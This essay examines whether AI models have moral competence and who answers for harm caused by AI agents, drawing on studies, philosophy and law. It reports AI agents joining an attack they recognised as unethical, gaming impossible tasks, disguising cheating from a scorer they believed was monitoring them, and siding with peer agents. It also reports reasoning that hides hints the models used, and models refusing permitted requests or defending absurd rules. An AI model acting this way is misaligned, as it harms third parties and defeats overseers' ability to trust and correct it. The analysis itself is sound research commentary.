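*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. The worry is that an AI system may perform well without being competent, just as a student who has memorised the answers to an ethics exam may get full marks without understanding them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that tests of performance face a "facsimile problem", because a model might imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

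The difference matters in practice. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the roadmap's authors works, gives the example of using a model to allocate organ transplants. A model that relied on resemblance to familiar cases might do well for months and then make a serious mistake with an unusual patient.

One way to test whether a model responds to reasons or only imitates doing so is to change the details of the case. Most tests use short stories in which the writer has already picked out the facts that matter. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, found that models did better than non-expert humans on stories like these, but several did worse than the humans when the important facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. An AI agent that reads a landlord's email also has to sort important facts from irrelevant ones. For example, it has to notice, among forty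 invoices and newsletters, that a tenant with a newborn baby has no heating.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Irrelevant changes to a case altered how many morally relevant features each of eight models listed, but had much less effect on their content. For example, a model might list "there is a baby and no heating" as one feature or split it into two without changing the content.

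Rewording a moral question can change a model's answer. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared several models with people and found that the models had a stronger bias towards doing nothing. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A woman who asked whether she should tell her sister a secret might get a "no", and then another "no" if she asked whether she should keep it from her, although the same reasons can't support both answers. The study suggested that these biases came from the way developers had turned the models into chatbots, so newer models may not share them.

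Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether models recognise the excuses that the argument from sapience relies on. In one of their stories, a general orders a strike during an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows, but orders a soldier, who also knows, to fire on that building. The model has to rate each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none.

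Grok-4.3, the most accurate of 32 models, agreed with the human judgments 58% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers. This was still some way behind the two psychologists who judged the cases independently, who agreed with each other 86.8% of the time. The study kept only the questions on which they agreed. Many of Grok-4.3's mistakes may have been about degree, since the models were better at judging which person in a story was more to blame than at choosing the exact level of blame.

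According to Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, models are also far too inclined to make users comply with rules, even absurd or unjust ones. A model that defends every rule may have learned that people should generally follow rules without learning what any particular rule is for.

These results show that current models recognise many moral reasons, at least when someone describes the situation to them. They seem less reliable when they must identify the reasons themselves or judge how much each one counts. Most people have the same weaknesses to some extent, and we still blame a clerk who steals from the till even if he never considered the shop's reputation.

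### Acting on them

Lazar calls the ability to recognise and understand reasons "analytical" competence, and the disposition to act on them "practical" competence. One doesn't guarantee the other. For example, a person can lie to a friend while thinking that it is wrong.

The July incident illustrates the gap. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the scope of their tasks, but joined it anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before it began, over 90% took part. They wrote that the attack might help the group find a way to cheat on the tasks, many of which were impossible. They were also generally inclined to help their "peers".

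The agents did respond to another reason. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers the tasks called for without doing the tasks. They did not simply submit these answers, because they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but because the agents believed it was, they put a great deal of effort into making their cheating look legitimate.

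The clerk would behave this way if he could see that the money in the till belonged to someone else but left it alone only when the manager was standing there to catch him. Fischer and Ravizza would still count him as having enough control to be responsible, because they think that an agent who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any such reason. That claim is doubtful for people and at least as doubtful for AI agents, whose training may have made them very sensitive to scores and much less sensitive to anything else.

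A better test is whether the agents could have acted on the moral reason itself, and there is a little evidence that they could. A reader's comment on LessWrong's page about the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes the report's account of one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. If that agent ran on the same model as others that joined, the model could act on this reason but seldom did, which would look more like weakness or indifference than inability. But one refusal among hundreds could also have come from a difference in what that agent had read. We would need to know how often similar agents refuse when given the same reason.

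Models do refuse harmful requests in ordinary use, and Lazar takes their skill at deciding which of millions of users' requests to answer as evidence of real competence. But his own finding about unjust rules makes refusals hard to interpret. If a model refuses to help someone get around a rule whether the rule is fair or ridiculous, the rule's fairness isn't why it refuses.

The July records are also limited as evidence. METR's investigators had so much material that they relied on often unreliable AI agents to analyse most of it. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. The agents they were studying faced impossible tasks in an artificial test, so we can't infer how often an agent in an office would behave similarly.

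### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Much of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote to themselves. Developers train the most capable models to produce a "chain of thought", which is written reasoning that comes before an answer or an action. This reasoning is itself part of the model's output, and it might have little to do with whatever leads to the answer, even if it reads like a record of the model's thinking.

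Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which the validity of a model's written steps was sometimes a surprisingly poor guide to whether its answer was correct. Some models even did better after training on invalid or meaningless steps. When a person works out a long division on paper, each line depends on the one before. These experiments suggest that this isn't always true of a model, although producing the steps does help models solve harder problems.

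In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, it had very probably used the hint. But the hint appeared in the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only about a quarter of these cases, and in that of DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. This is similar to an employee copying a colleague's answer and then writing out a page of workings. Both models are now old, and the result may not hold for their successors.

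We can sometimes check a stated reason against a long run of behaviour. The July agents wrote that a scorer would read their records, and then worked for days on ways to alter those records. This effort would be hard to explain if that belief played no part in it. The agents also wrote that the attack was unethical, but in most cases these remarks don't seem to have affected what they did afterwards. The remarks may express a reason that the agents recognised but judged to be outweighed, or they may only be the sort of thing people write before doing something dubious. We can't tell which from the records alone.

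Another method is to look inside the model, as Yu and colleagues did with five small ones. They trained a simple program to tell, from a model's internal activity, whether a character in a story had acted on purpose. When they shifted that activity toward "on purpose" just before the model gave its verdict, the model assigned more blame. Shifting it the other way reduced the blame, and random shifts of the same size didn't have the same effect. They got similar results for whether the character had a duty to prevent the harm. Both results held in all five models, as long as the shift came at the right stage of processing.

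This is good evidence that something in these models plays the role that an excuse plays for us. The models' judgments of how much someone was to blame depended on whether they represented him as having meant to do it. But the models were judging characters in a story, and the experiment doesn't show that representations of their own intentions would influence them. These models were also far smaller than the ones that run the best agents.

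Frankfurt's view also requires an agent to be aware of its own desires. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted patterns of activity linked to particular concepts into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, identified the concept about a fifth of the time and rarely claimed to notice one when he had inserted nothing. So a model can have some access to its own states, but an agent that noticed its own motives this rarely would be a poor judge of them.

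People often misreport their reasons too. The clerk might sincerely say that he took £50 because the owner underpaid him, when he really wanted a night out. His mistake doesn't excuse him, because he was still able to see that the money wasn't his and leave it there. A model's false explanations don't excuse it either, but they make it harder to hold the model answerable. We ask for someone's reasons so that we can dispute them and perhaps change what she does. If a model's real reasons differ from the ones it gives, we may refute its stated reasons without changing its behavior.

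### Keeping commitments

Suppose an AI agent tells a charity on Monday that it will never share donors' addresses. On Thursday a fundraiser asks for them in a friendly way, and the agent sends them. A person who did this would have broken a promise, and she would know it when the charity complained. It is less clear that the agent made a promise at all. Even if its statement counts as an assertion, which some philosophers dispute, it may have had no influence on what the agent did on Thursday.

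Millière and Buckner report that models' answers vary with the wording of the prompt, which casts doubt on whether they have stable beliefs. They also describe an attempt to find beliefs by training a program to detect, from a model's internal activity, when the model was processing a true statement. The program did worse than chance on negations of the statements it was trained on, apparently because it had learned to detect some superficial feature that true statements often share. The failure of this one method isn't strong evidence that models have no beliefs.

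*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can answer from incompatible standpoints and has no single one of its own. A novelist can also write convincingly from incompatible standpoints, such as a murderer's and a saint's, but there are things she herself won't do. For a model, we would need to find out whether anything stays the same across all the characters it can play.

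After its initial training, a model can imitate a vast number of characters. Lazar thinks further training makes one of them dominant, so that the model behaves with fairly consistent preferences. If he is right, Claude's refusal to help with a crime this week is some evidence of what it will do next week, as a person's refusal would be. This further training seems to have worked well enough for businesses to trust such agents with a wide range of tasks.

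The July agents also kept to some arrangements with each other. They adopted words for telling others to stop or hold off and for marking who was in charge of a piece of work, although they didn't always coordinate well. One agent recruited others for experiments that could ruin their chances on their own tasks. It told another agent that it had nothing left to lose, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. This looks much like the exchange of reasons that Brandom thinks sapience requires, even though its purpose was to cheat.

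These arrangements lasted a few days at most, and the agents kept track of them mainly through the shared messages. People use diaries and contracts for the same purpose, so relying on a written record isn't a problem in itself. A more serious worry is that the agents kept their commitments to each other better than any commitment to stay within their assigned tasks. An agent can be loyal to its collaborators without a settled view about what it should help them do.

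Commitments also require more than consistent preferences. A cat may refuse the same brand of food every day for years without committing itself to anything. Someone who has made a commitment can recognise that she has failed to keep it, and either make up for the failure or explain why she no longer thinks the commitment was a good one. Muhammad's small test found no clear sign of this in Claude Sonnet, and there is still little evidence that AI agents do it over weeks or months without reminders.

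### Why Keshet thinks sampling is not choosing

All of this testing would be a waste of time if language models were the wrong kind of thing to be responsible. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that they are. His argument concerns transformers, the type of neural network on which nearly all large language models are based:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
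2. To make commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Transformers have no thoughts that mean anything to them and can't regard their actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. So transformers can't be morally responsible.

Keshet supports the first premise by comparing a man who deceives someone with a man who injures someone during an epileptic seizure. The lie expresses a commitment, even if a bad one, and the seizure doesn't. This is plausible as long as the standard for what counts as a commitment isn't too demanding. A father who forgets to collect his daughter from school hasn't committed himself to leaving her there, but he is to blame because she was relying on him and he could have remembered.

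The second premise depends on what philosophers call intentionality, the way a thought can be about something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't one, she is mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet calls the woman's kind of intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. He thinks only a being with the intrinsic kind can make a promise, because it has to understand what it has promised and be able to tell later whether it has kept its promise.

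Keshet says that a person acts freely if she acts for reasons and the action is her own, and that the third premise doesn't require an agent's choices to be random or uncaused. So he can't, and doesn't, object to language models merely because causes determine what they do.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, or piece of text. A program then picks one, often partly at random (called sampling), and the process repeats. Keshet argues that nothing in this process deliberates or commits itself to an answer. Randomness can lead a model to answer the same question differently on different days, but it doesn't make the model free, just as it doesn't make a roulette wheel free. He thinks the same is true of models that write out their reasoning first, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

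Keshet is right that picking a token at random isn't choosing, but this doesn't show that models can't choose, because any choosing may happen elsewhere. Suppose an agent tidying a company's files is about to either delete a folder or keep it, and we change only what the agent knows about the folder.

| What the agent has learned | Probability that the next step is "delete" | Probability that it is "keep" |
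|---|---|---|
| The folder is two years old | 90% | 10% |
| It holds the only copy of a colleague's research | 3% | 97% |
| It holds the only copy, and the colleague has asked for its deletion | 85% | 15% |

The random pick comes after these probabilities are computed. If the agent is responding to a reason, its response is the change from 90% to 3%, which is not random. Always taking the more probable step, a method Keshet himself mentions, would remove the randomness, and the agent would then delete the first folder, keep the second and delete the third. Whether this amounts to acting for a reason is still an open question, but the random pick does not affect the answer.

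### Tokens and neurons

Someone could describe the colleague in much the same way as Keshet describes the model. When she decides to keep a file, electrical signals pass between her brain cells, which release chemicals partly at random. No cell deliberates or makes a commitment. We don't conclude that she never acts for reasons, because descriptions of her cells and of her reasons can both be true.

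Developers first train a model to predict the next token, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all the model does. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the "redescription fallacy". The same inference fails for humans, because natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors to have children, but those brains can also do other things, such as prove theorems.

The comparison with neurons shows only that a token-level description of a system doesn't rule out its responding to reasons. A description of a thermostat's wiring doesn't rule this out either, yet thermostats don't respond to reasons. To tell whether a system responds to reasons, as a colleague does and a thermostat doesn't, we have to look at what its parts do together. Experiments like Yu and colleagues' help because they test whether a model contains something that represents a reason and whether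 it affects the result.

Keshet anticipates a reply from functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. He answers that a model could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. That is true, and a giant table of prepared answers might do this. His answer works against someone who looks only at behaviour, but most functionalists also consider how a system's internal states affect each other.

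Keshet might say that the woman's thoughts mean something to her, whereas a model's states, however well organised, mean nothing to the model. If meaning something to someone involves feeling, his second premise assumes that sapience isn't enough without sentience, and he would need to argue for that. If it involves being able to use a thought, notice that it is wrong and correct it, we can test models for it. Keshet says he takes no side on what intrinsic intentionality ultimately consists of, so it is hard to see how he can be sure that no transformer has it.

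### Training on their own outputs

Keshet also appeals to how models learn. He says that developers train them to predict the next token in human writing, always giving them the correct earlier text to continue from, and that sampling "is not used during training". On his account, models learn which words tend to go together, regardless of truth, and never learn from the consequences of their own output.

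That is a fair description of the first stage of training, but developers of current models then use reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts at a task, often by sampling, and receives higher scores for better attempts. Training then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Keshet says his argument covers reasoning models, which developers train this way, so he is wrong that sampling plays no part in their training.

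Suppose a model is learning to repair faulty programs. In the first stage, it learns from people's repairs to predict what they would type next. In the second, it tries a repair, a computer runs the program, and the attempt gets no reward if the program still crashes. The model is now learning from the results of its own actions, because the reward depends on whether the repair works.

Millière and Buckner discuss two arguments that build on this sort of training. One is that rewarding accurate answers can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. The other, from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, is that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs for their usefulness in reaching a goal over several steps. If either argument is right, Keshet's picture of a closed world of words is out of date. An agent that runs a command and reads the error message also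 gets information from outside its training text, though only about a small part of the world.

However, reinforcement learning makes an agent better at getting a high score, which may have nothing to do with right and wrong. It doesn't make the agent responsive to moral reasons. A boy rewarded only for good marks might study hard, or he might learn to cheat. Keshet is wrong about how current models learn, but the way they do learn gives us a new reason to doubt that they care about what is fair.

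His strongest point doesn't depend on sampling or training. He describes a model that says people ought to keep their promises and later defends breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. This is the problem about commitments again, and it is a real one. But the failure he describes doesn't follow from the models being transformers, and newer models might do better.

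### Less of an agent than a bacterium?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, doubt that current AI systems are agents at all. They point out that a bacterium constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. In their view, an AI system only pursues objectives people have programmed into it and can't adapt by itself when circumstances change.

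The second half of this claim was more convincing in 2025. The July agents found that their tasks were impossible, looked for another way to succeed, and changed their plans repeatedly as they learned more. They were certainly adapting, though in ways the people who set the tasks didn't want. The first half is still partly true, because the agents chose their own methods but their aim of passing the test came from OpenAI.

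It isn't obvious why having aims they didn't choose should stop AI systems from being agents. A bacterium didn't choose its aim of surviving either. An accountant who balances the books for her employer is still acting, and if she invents a receipt to make the figures come out right, she can't defend herself by saying that her employer gave her the task.

Formosa and colleagues have a better argument about autonomy, by which they mean the ability to direct one's own life. An autonomous person can reflect on her values and change them, and has worthwhile options. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone without such options, a man trapped in a pit who can decide only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. They think AI systems can weigh options but can't revise the basic values that developers imposed on them, and in this respect they compare the systems to people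 who grew up under severe oppression.

The comparison supports only a weaker conclusion. We may blame someone less for cruel beliefs if her family punished every question she asked, but we usually still consider her an agent. If she can still see that the person in front of her is suffering, she may be responsible for ignoring it. Her responsibility depends on whether she can use some of her values to criticise others she holds. There is little evidence so far that a model can do this lastingly, because a change of mind in one conversation normally doesn't affect the next.

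Formosa and colleagues accept that a limited kind of artificial moral agent could exist in future, and they don't think it would have to be conscious. So their objection is to what AI systems can do now, while Keshet's is to the nature of transformers.

### The case for current models

Lazar makes the strongest case that current AI systems do respond to reasons in this way. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, which is close to the definition of sapience without self-awareness. He thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Until about 2022, he considered it fanciful that any AI system could be normatively competent at all, so he was not predisposed to this view.

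He invites sceptics to give a capable model a dilemma of their own and compare its answer with what most people would say. He also describes asking two models to help with his research by finding people who had asked on internet forums how to get round unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's Codex flatly refused. Claude was reluctant but explained its concerns, and was reassured when he answered them. If the content of his answers changed Claude's response, this is a small example of responding to reasons in the social sense as well as the psychological one. We would want to know whether a bad answer given just as confidently would also have reassured it.

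Lazar's argument is convincing about advice. A system that can find the morally important facts in an unfamiliar dilemma, explain why they matter and answer objections seems to be doing more than repeating what it has read. But Lazar says that his laboratory has mostly studied whether models can recognise reasons, and that people who want to become better don't usually start with a doctorate in moral philosophy. He and Howells-Whitaker think that current systems are still not persons.

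The best evidence for sapience in current AI systems concerns their ability to recognise moral reasons, which by itself matters least for blame. JoJo, the dictator's son, could not see that torture was wrong, and this seemed to excuse him. The July agents apparently could see that what they were doing was wrong, so if they have an excuse, it must be a different one. They might have very little power to act on the moral reasons they recognise, or they might have no lasting point of view from which to answer for ignoring them.

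| Condition | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral reasons | Models do well on described dilemmas, and irrelevant details affect the form of their answers more than the content | Rewording a question could reverse older models' advice; models defend unjust rules; the best model matched human judgments of responsibility and blame 58% of the time in Yu and colleagues' test | Mostly met when someone describes the case, less clearly when the agent must notice the reasons itself |
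| Acting on moral reasons | Models refuse many harmful requests, and at least one July agent refused to join the attack | Over 90% of the established July agents that METR counted joined it, though agents recognised that it was wrong | Met sometimes, but unreliably |
| Giving the reasons that drive the output | The July agents' stated belief about a scorer fits days of their behaviour; in small models, changing how the model represents an intention changes how much it blames | Models often leave out hints that they have used, and invalid reasoning can come before a correct answer | Mixed |
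| Keeping commitments | Training gives a model fairly consistent preferences, and the July agents kept some arrangements for days | Answers vary with the prompt, and there is little sign that models notice and repair a broken commitment unprompted | Not yet shown |

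## Could an AI system be held responsible in practice, and who answers if it cannot?

Even if an AI system met every condition for responsibility, anyone who wanted to blame it would still have to identify what they were blaming. This is rarely a problem with people, because each person has one body. If a man apologises for throwing a stone, we can tell whether he is the one who threw it. But thousands of copies of an AI model may run at once, and the parts of an AI agent may belong to several companies.

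### Which thing would be to blame?

Suppose a letting agency uses a language model agent to answer its email, and ten thousand other businesses are using the same model that afternoon. A tenant explains that she is behind with her rent because she has been ill, and attaches a letter from her doctor. The agent forwards the letter to her landlord, who had no right to see it.

If the tenant blames the model's weights, that also means blaming copies of the model that behaved well. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any text. They would explain any tendency to be careless with private letters, but every copy has the same weights, including one at a dentist's that has just refused to forward a similar letter. The attack on Hugging Face raises the same problem if the agent that refused to take part ran on the same model as agents that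 joined in.

She might instead blame the running copy of the model that dealt with her email. That copy did the forwarding, but it may have lasted only a few minutes. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the language model inside an agent has no memory of earlier requests. If the tenant complains the next day, a new copy will reply, and any apology it makes will be for something an earlier copy did.

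She might blame the character she had been writing to, which is the same in every copy and may survive when developers replace the weights with a newer version. But a character can't act by itself. If an actor playing Macbeth really stabbed someone, we would blame the actor.

The remaining candidate is the whole agent, including its tools and memory. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on long-running agents that remember past dealings, because people can have lasting relationships with them. The table shows what some common responses to wrongdoing would mean for each candidate.

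| | Blame | Apology | Retraining | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Covers every copy, including those that behaved well | Possible only through a running copy | Changes every copy that uses the new weights | Stops every agent that depends on them, unless somebody has a backup |
| One running copy | Picks out the copy that forwarded the letter | Possible until its task ends | Doesn't affect a copy that is already running | Happens anyway when the task ends |
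| The character | Covers every copy that presents it | Any copy can give one in its name | May alter the character or replace it | Needs retraining or new instructions, because there is no separate file to delete |
| The whole agent | Picks out the agent that forwarded the letter and has a record of it | Can come with a lasting change in how it handles letters | Changes the model but leaves the memory and tools | Removes the agent, and perhaps the record of what it did |

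The whole agent is the most promising of these, because the tenant can complain to it and see whether it behaves differently next month. But its owner can change it in ways that nobody can change a person. The agency might switch to another company's model and keep the old memory, so that the agent apologises for a decision a different model made. Or it might open a second branch and copy the agent with its memory. Both copies would then have a record of forwarding the letter, but it would be strange if both owed the tenant an apology.

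Retraining is also unlike what we do when we blame people. A man who is persuaded that he was wrong changes his mind for a reason. Retraining the model might make its copies more careful without giving any of them a reason, much as the surgeon changed overnight how the clerk made decisions. That may be a sensible way to protect other tenants, but it treats the agent as something to repair. Deletion would punish the agent only if the agent could lose something it cared about, and deletion might destroy the evidence the tenant needed to find out which people were at fault.

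### The responsibility gap

If AI systems can't be responsible, it seems natural to blame the people who make and use them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this isn't always fair. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they know what the machine will do and can control it. But if a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory, its maker hasn't written all the rules it follows and its operator can't predict them. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, quotes Matthias's description of cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. These are responsibility gaps, and the argument that they exist runs roughly like this:

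1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she had some control over whether it happened and could have foreseen it.
2. Some machines cause harm that no person could have foreseen or had enough control over.
3. Those machines are not themselves responsible.
4. So there are harms for which it is not fair to blame anyone.

Robert Sparrow gave the argument its best-known example in 2007. An autonomous weapon bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It hasn't malfunctioned, and nobody ordered the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow thought the programmers might not be to blame, since they may have warned the army about this risk, and a more autonomous weapon's decisions are less attributable to them. He ruled out the commander, who sent the weapon out but couldn't predict what it would do, and the weapon itself,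 because he thought nobody could punish it. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody who can answer for the deaths.

The first premise is nearly the same as that of the argument from sapience. Anyone who excuses a dog because it couldn't have known better must also excuse a programmer who couldn't have known better. Critics of Matthias and Sparrow therefore usually dispute the second premise, by trying to find a human who had more control than the argument assumes.

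### The person who pressed the button

Calderonio argues that a human is responsible because machines do nothing until a human starts them. He imagines a car factory where somebody presses a button and robots do everything else. When a part is missing, the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio says they didn't decide to do this, because they were running a program that made them adaptable from the beginning. He adds that a machine can't object to being switched on, whereas an animal can choose whether to respond to a stimulus.

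This shows that a human is always one of the causes, which Matthias never denied. But the woman who unknowingly set off an explosion by flipping a switch was also a cause, and she probably wasn't to blame. Calderonio accepts that it may be too much to hold someone who presses a button entirely responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor control. His contrast with animals is also weaker than it looks, because current models refuse many requests. They can't refuse to be switched on, but that doesn't distinguish them from people, who don't agree to be born.

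A better reply points to the control people had earlier, as with the driver who was responsible for getting drunk. Baum and colleagues describe the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approved every reply, she might as well write them herself. So she sets rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask her, and later reads its records and improves the rules. Managers control their employees in much the same way. But an employee learns what her manager cares about by working with him, and he can ask whether she understands why something matters. The research leader can't rely on this with an agent, so she has to write down much more of what matters to her.

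Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, and argue that responsibility lies in a different place for each. Suppose, for example, that the agent sends a journalist unpublished results. The leader may never have told it they were confidential. She may have told it, but the software turned her words into the wrong rule. The agent may have had the right rule and broken it. Or the leader may have ignored records showing that it nearly did the same thing last week.

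The responsibility gap is hardest to close when the agent breaks a clear rule and the leader has checked its records carefully. On the view that she is strictly answerable for what it does, she still owes her colleagues an explanation. That seems right, and it is more than Sparrow's example might lead us to expect. But her colleagues would have no reason to resent her, so they might have nobody to blame even after she explains what happened.

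### Sharing it out

Developers usually have more control over an agent than its user does. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI-funded report, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) discuss how users, developers and agents might share responsibility for risky decisions. They distinguish an agent that copies its user's attitude to risk from one that works like an off-the-shelf tool, with limits set by the developer. If an agent loses a couple's savings on a wild investment because it was imitating the husband's love of gambling, he seems more to blame than the developer. The developer seems more to blame if theyבuilt the agent to take such risks and didn't tell him.

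Burgess divides responsibility among the parts of the system as well. On his view, the language model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt, the program around it for acting on the response, and the agent's owner has "ultimate responsibility" for the agent. He uses such terms very broadly, since his theory also allows a door handle to promise to open a door. His method might help an engineer find which part went wrong, but that is different from finding someone who deserves blame.

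Sometimes there is no responsibility to share among the people involved. If the developer, the owner and the user all took reasonable care, and none of them could have expected the harm, it would be unfair to blame any of them, even for a share of it. Someone who thinks companies can be responsible agents might still blame the company.

Such cases are probably rarer than Matthias and Sparrow suggest, because people can be at fault without foreseeing exactly what will happen. A man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is at fault if a child picks it up, even though he couldn't have predicted which child would. Once developers know that their agents sometimes break into other people's computers, they can't claim to be completely surprised by the next break-in, even if nobody could have predicted the target.

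Lawmakers can also accept that nobody is to blame and still decide who pays. A revised European Union directive on product liability, which member states must put into effect by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. Injured people must show that a product was defective and caused their injury, but not that its maker was careless. Calderonio reports the objection that rules like this avoid the moral question. These rules do avoid it, but they help the victim even if philosophers never answer it. The objection is stronger in Sparrow's example, because the families of soldiers killed as they surrendered would probably want more than money.

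### Whom people actually blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people in the UK and the US assign blame when an AI system is involved. In each of five studies, participants read a story in which someone lost money to a bank hack. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party. Each party had its own scale, so participants could give both the human and the AI high ratings for blame.

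In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which the system did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. The second study recruited 159 people and varied how much the AI decided for itself. The third recruited 160 and swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions. The table shows the average blame ratings in the second and third studies.

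| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides to seek money and influence, and chooses hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the human to hack accounts, and he does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and he chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

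When only one party chose the hacking, participants mostly blamed that party, whether it was human or not. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, they were harder on the human. They gave a blame rating of 87 to a human who obeyed an AI and 47 to an AI that obeyed a human. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less able to depart from its instructions. But autonomy can't fully explain the results, because participants blamed the AI no more when it chose its own goal than when it chose only how to reach a goal the user had set.

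The fourth study added the developer, who had either ignored tests showing that the AI could attack banks or never run the tests. People thought a user who had ordered the hacking was more to blame than the developer, although they thought the developer could better foresee the harm. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but had little effect on their ratings of the AI.

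In the last study, the AI system in the story consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79 and the model's at 70. They rated the user's blame at 28, down from 50 when the story had a single AI, although he did the same thing in both versions. If people react to companies the same way, which the study didn't test, a company might escape some blame by describing its software in more detail.

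These ratings don't show that an AI system can deserve blame. Someone who gives a machine 78 may resent it, or may only mean that the machine is where things went wrong, as when we blame a faulty boiler for a cold house. The stories were also fictional and all concerned the same crime. But the results suggest that people will find someone or something to blame when an AI system causes harm, and the greater danger may be that they blame the wrong one. In an earlier study by Joo, cited by Carro and Lagnado, people who saw an AI system as having a mind blamed it more and held the humans less accountable.

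### Arresting a ship

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think we can make an AI system answer for harm without deciding whether it has a mind. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society gives to something because doing so is useful. A society can grant some of these without the others, just as a person may have the right to use land but not to sell it. An AI system might be able to sign contracts and face sanctions without being able to vote, and without anyone believing it is conscious.

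Leibo and colleagues' main example of where this would help is an AI system that earns enough money to rent its own computers. Its owner dies, and it keeps running for years before it harms someone, leaving nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hiding behind a chain of companies. Courts solved that problem by letting people sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't come forward to pay, a court can seize the ship and sell it. Similarly, a court might take the AI system's money or stop its software from running.

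For this to work, people have to be able to find the system and show that it is the one that harmed them. Leibo and colleagues say it must be "addressable", meaning it has something like a registered name that stays the same over time. Such a name would also help the tenant whose letter the agent forwarded. A register could record what counted as the same agent after the agency changed its model or made a copy, even if philosophers disagreed.

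This is a reasonable way to get victims compensated. But Leibo and colleagues also want to include culpability in the bundle, and they think a community gives moral personhood just as it gives legal personhood. This makes it hard to explain how a community could be mistaken about who is to blame. In 1386 a court in Falaise, in Normandy, had a pig executed for killing a child. Leibo and colleagues could say that the practice served no purpose, but the pig wouldn't have deserved to be executed even if the practice had made farmers keep their pigs locked up.

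A more practical objection is that companies could use AI personhood to shift blame. Losing a ship costs its owner a great deal, but an AI agent may be very cheap to replace. A company could give an agent a hundred dollars, let it make the risky decisions, and abandon it when somebody sued. In 2024 Air Canada tried a simpler version of this after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

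Leibo and colleagues could answer that the bundle is flexible. A law could require an agent to carry insurance, or make it liable in addition to its owner. Those rules would stop the obvious abuses. But if the owner remains fully liable, there is much less reason to make the agent a legal person, so the proposal makes most sense for systems that have no owner.

### What the law currently says

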